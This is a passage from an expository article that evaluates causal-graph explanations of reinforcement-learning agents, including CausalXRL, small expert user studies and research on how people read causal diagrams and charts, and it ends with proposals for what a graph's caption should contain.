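CausalXRL did best in every environment except CartPole, the simplest. But the comparison doesn't show that the graph was responsible. CausalXRL combines many trees, which often predict better than a single tree, with or without a graph. A fairer comparison would have used the same kind of model without the graph. The test also covered only situations in which the local graph had an arrow into the action. For each parent of the action, the model could also use variables that the graph did not identify as causes, so some of the accuracy may have come from those.

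Even a perfect score for predicting actions would be little evidence that the arrows are correct, because a variable can predict an action without influencing it. A frost warning on a road sign would predict the heater's setting very well, although the agent never sees the sign. The driving network that relied on a brake light also predicted its driver's actions well. In addition, a test on actions checks only the arrows that lead into actions, so it doesn't test an arrow from blue Ranged units to red Heavies.

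Yu and colleagues prove that their models of the environment can predict more accurately when the graph has more arrows, because each prediction can draw on more information. An engineer who chose a graph by accuracy alone would therefore tend to end up with one that has nearly every arrow, which would explain nothing. For this reason, Yu and colleagues also tested their method in an artificial environment where they knew the true arrows and had added misleading correlations. The method classified 99.3% of the possible dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0% for a network that started from a graph with every arrow and relied on its learned weights. This kind of test can check the arrows only in an environment simple enough for someone to know them already.

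### Eight experts

Zhang and colleagues also showed their graphs to eight experienced players of strategy games, who had played for more than 1,000 hours on average. Each player predicted what would happen next in a game, once with a local graph and once without. Without the graph, players could look back at earlier moments of the game and see scores for how much each variable had contributed to the agent's decision (*SHAP values*). With the graph, they couldn't look back.

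All eight answered correctly with the graph and four did without it, so four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse. If the graph made no difference, and each of those four was equally likely to do better with or without it, all four would do better in the same condition one time in eight. The result is encouraging, but it could easily be luck. Zhang and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical comparisons.

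The questions may also have favoured players who had the graph. One asked which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavies. A player with the graph can answer by following an arrow, while a player without it has to work out the strategy. This tests whether people can read the graph. Giving some players a graph with a few wrong arrows would have tested whether they need a correct one.

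The players' comments are more informative than the scores. One player, E5, was puzzled by the loop between Heavy and Ranged units and understood it as a trade-off only after the experimenter explained it. This shows that a loop can confuse an expert, but one case can't show how often this happens. E5 also wanted the global graph to show whether each effect was positive or negative.

Another player, E8, said the directed links made them "feel more confident in predicting the agent's next moves" than SHAP values did. The players rated the local graphs highly for trust, between 4.00 and 4.75 out of 5. But an arrow can make someone more confident even when it is wrong, and the much larger study by Madumal and colleagues found no significant effect on trust.

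### How people read causal diagrams

Larger studies have tested how well people use causal diagrams, though not diagrams of agents. Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*, asked 1,718 people how a new student could avoid gaining weight. One group saw a diagram of the causes of weight gain, with plus and minus signs on the arrows. A second group read the same information as text, and a third got only the question. The best answer was to maintain a healthy diet.

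Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, repeated the comparison with 337 people and four questions about weight, diabetes and saving for retirement. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both studies:

| Study | No information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | 61.6% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

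In both studies, people who got correct and relevant information made worse decisions than people who got none. The differences between text and diagram were not significant, so the arrows probably did not cause the worse decisions.

Prior experience seems to be part of the explanation. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked people about managing diabetes. Causal information helped people with no experience of the disease, but people who had diabetes or cared for someone with it did worse when given it. The information also made people with experience less confident and people without experience more confident.

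Kleinberg and colleagues asked people to explain their answers. Many used information that wasn't in the diagram, such as their own preferences or guesses about side effects and how hard a change would be. Among people who saw a diagram, those who said they had relied only on the information provided were more likely to be right.

These results suggest that a graph of an agent might help a newcomer more than an expert. An experienced player who sees no arrow from workers to money may mentally add one or stop trusting the rest of the graph. Kleinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted a causal model less if it left out something they expected.

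In *Once Upon A Time In Visualization*, Choudhry, Sharma and colleagues (2020) labelled the nodes with letters so that participants' prior beliefs would not affect their answers. They compared ordinary node-and-arrow graphs with *Hasse diagrams*, which lay out events along a time axis. Some participants also got a written summary of what happened in the system. The 134 participants gave 3,216 answers in total to multiple-choice questions about what had affected what. Only 51.6% of the answers were correct, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

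People did better with the ordinary graphs than with the Hasse diagrams, and better with a summary than without one. The summaries worked best when they described each step in turn instead of the total effect. Reading the summaries took an average of 23.6 extra seconds for every two questions.

Text therefore helped in this study and hurt in the other two, but the tasks were different. Choudhry and colleagues asked participants what a diagram showed, while Zheng and Kleinberg and their colleagues asked what someone should do, which a person can get wrong even after reading a diagram correctly.

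Researchers have also tested whether people can judge which graph the data support. In a study by Kale and colleagues, described in *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations* (Borland, Wang and Gotz, 2024), participants compared DAGs with and without a particular arrow and often overestimated or underestimated how likely each graph was. A reader given a learned graph and charts of the agent's log may be no better at checking the graph.

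### How people read ordinary charts

The research in this part tested only charts, not DAGs, but it shows how readily people infer causal arrows that aren't drawn. In *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data* (2019), people saw more causation in bar graphs than in scatter plots of the same pairs of variables, partly because the bar graphs combined the data into two groups while the scatter plots showed every point. Merging an agent's log into two bars, one for "heater on" and one for "heater off", might have the same effect.

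Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*, measured what people believe before they see any data. They showed 92 people 56 pairs of things and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how much one causes the other. For ice cream sales and shark attacks, 86 of the 92 chose the lowest rating. A new group of 229 people then rated the same pairs while looking at charts of invented data.

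Both the earlier beliefs and the charts affected the new ratings. Going from no association to the strongest one raised the rating by about 1.26 points for pairs that few people had thought causal, and by 1.01 points for pairs that many had. So the charts still changed ratings when people already had a strong opinion, but by less.

Several of the same researchers studied what people notice in a chart in *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026). They showed scatter plots to 60 people online and interviewed another ten in person, giving different people the same dots with different variable names. When at least one pair of names suggested a strong causal link, such as engine power and car price, 34% of the online descriptions used explicitly causal language, compared with fewer than 3% when the names suggested only weak links. In the interviews, people often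 explained away patterns that conflicted with their beliefs, for example by supposing the data came from an unusual group. One participant wrote "Don't trust it" on a chart in which grades rose with coffee consumption.

Three of the charts had blood pressure on the horizontal axis, where people usually put the cause, and alcohol consumption on the vertical axis. Everyone still described alcohol as the cause. This was a small test, and an arrow shows direction much more explicitly than an axis does. But it suggests that readers might not notice when an arrow between two familiar variables is backwards, because they may see the direction they expect.

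*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2024) found that people drew better causal conclusions, but took longer to answer, when they saw a chart of one group next to a chart of similar cases outside the group. If the heater's agent sometimes departs from its policy, an analyst could chart steps with the heater on next to steps with the same weather and starting temperature but the heater off.

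### What a caption should include

The problems in these studies suggest what a caption for a graph of an agent should contain:

- *Where the arrows came from.* Madumal and colleagues drew theirs by hand, Yu and colleagues used independence tests, and Zhang and colleagues estimated effects. The drawings look alike, but a reader should doubt them for different reasons.
- *The policy that produced the data*, including how often the agent acted at random and, in a game, who the opponent was. Otherwise readers may mistake the agent's habits for facts about its environment.
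- *The time step*, and whether each node stands for one moment or for all of them. This would have helped E5 with the loop. If the log has a row only when something changes, as in CausalXRL, the caption should mention that too.
- *Variables left out*, both those missing from the data and those the analyst used but didn't draw. The caption should mention any hidden common causes that the analyst suspects.
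- *How certain each arrow is*, and how the graph changes under a stricter or looser rule. The caption should also warn that a missing arrow may reflect a lack of data.

For a learned summary graph of the heater, the caption might be:

> We used independence tests to learn these arrows from 5,000 one-minute steps. The agent followed its usual policy but chose the heater setting at random in 10% of steps. The arrow from R to H means the agent reads the room temperature before it sets the heater. The arrow from H to R means the heater affects the room one minute later. The log omits sunlight and the temperature of the walls. The arrow from O to R appeared in 80 of 100 resampled logs, and the others appeared in all 100. A missing arrow may mean only that we had too little data.

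None of these studies tested a caption like this one. The best evidence that words help people read a graph comes from the summaries in Choudhry and colleagues' study, but they described what happened in the system, not how reliable the arrows were.

A long caption may also do harm, because extra information can lead to worse decisions on familiar topics. Kleinberg and colleagues describe earlier research in which showing people only the relevant part of a causal model improved their choices. Highlighting that part within the full model worked about as well. A designer explaining why the heater came on could therefore highlight the arrows into H, grey out the rest of the graph, and put the caption underneath for anyone who wants to check.
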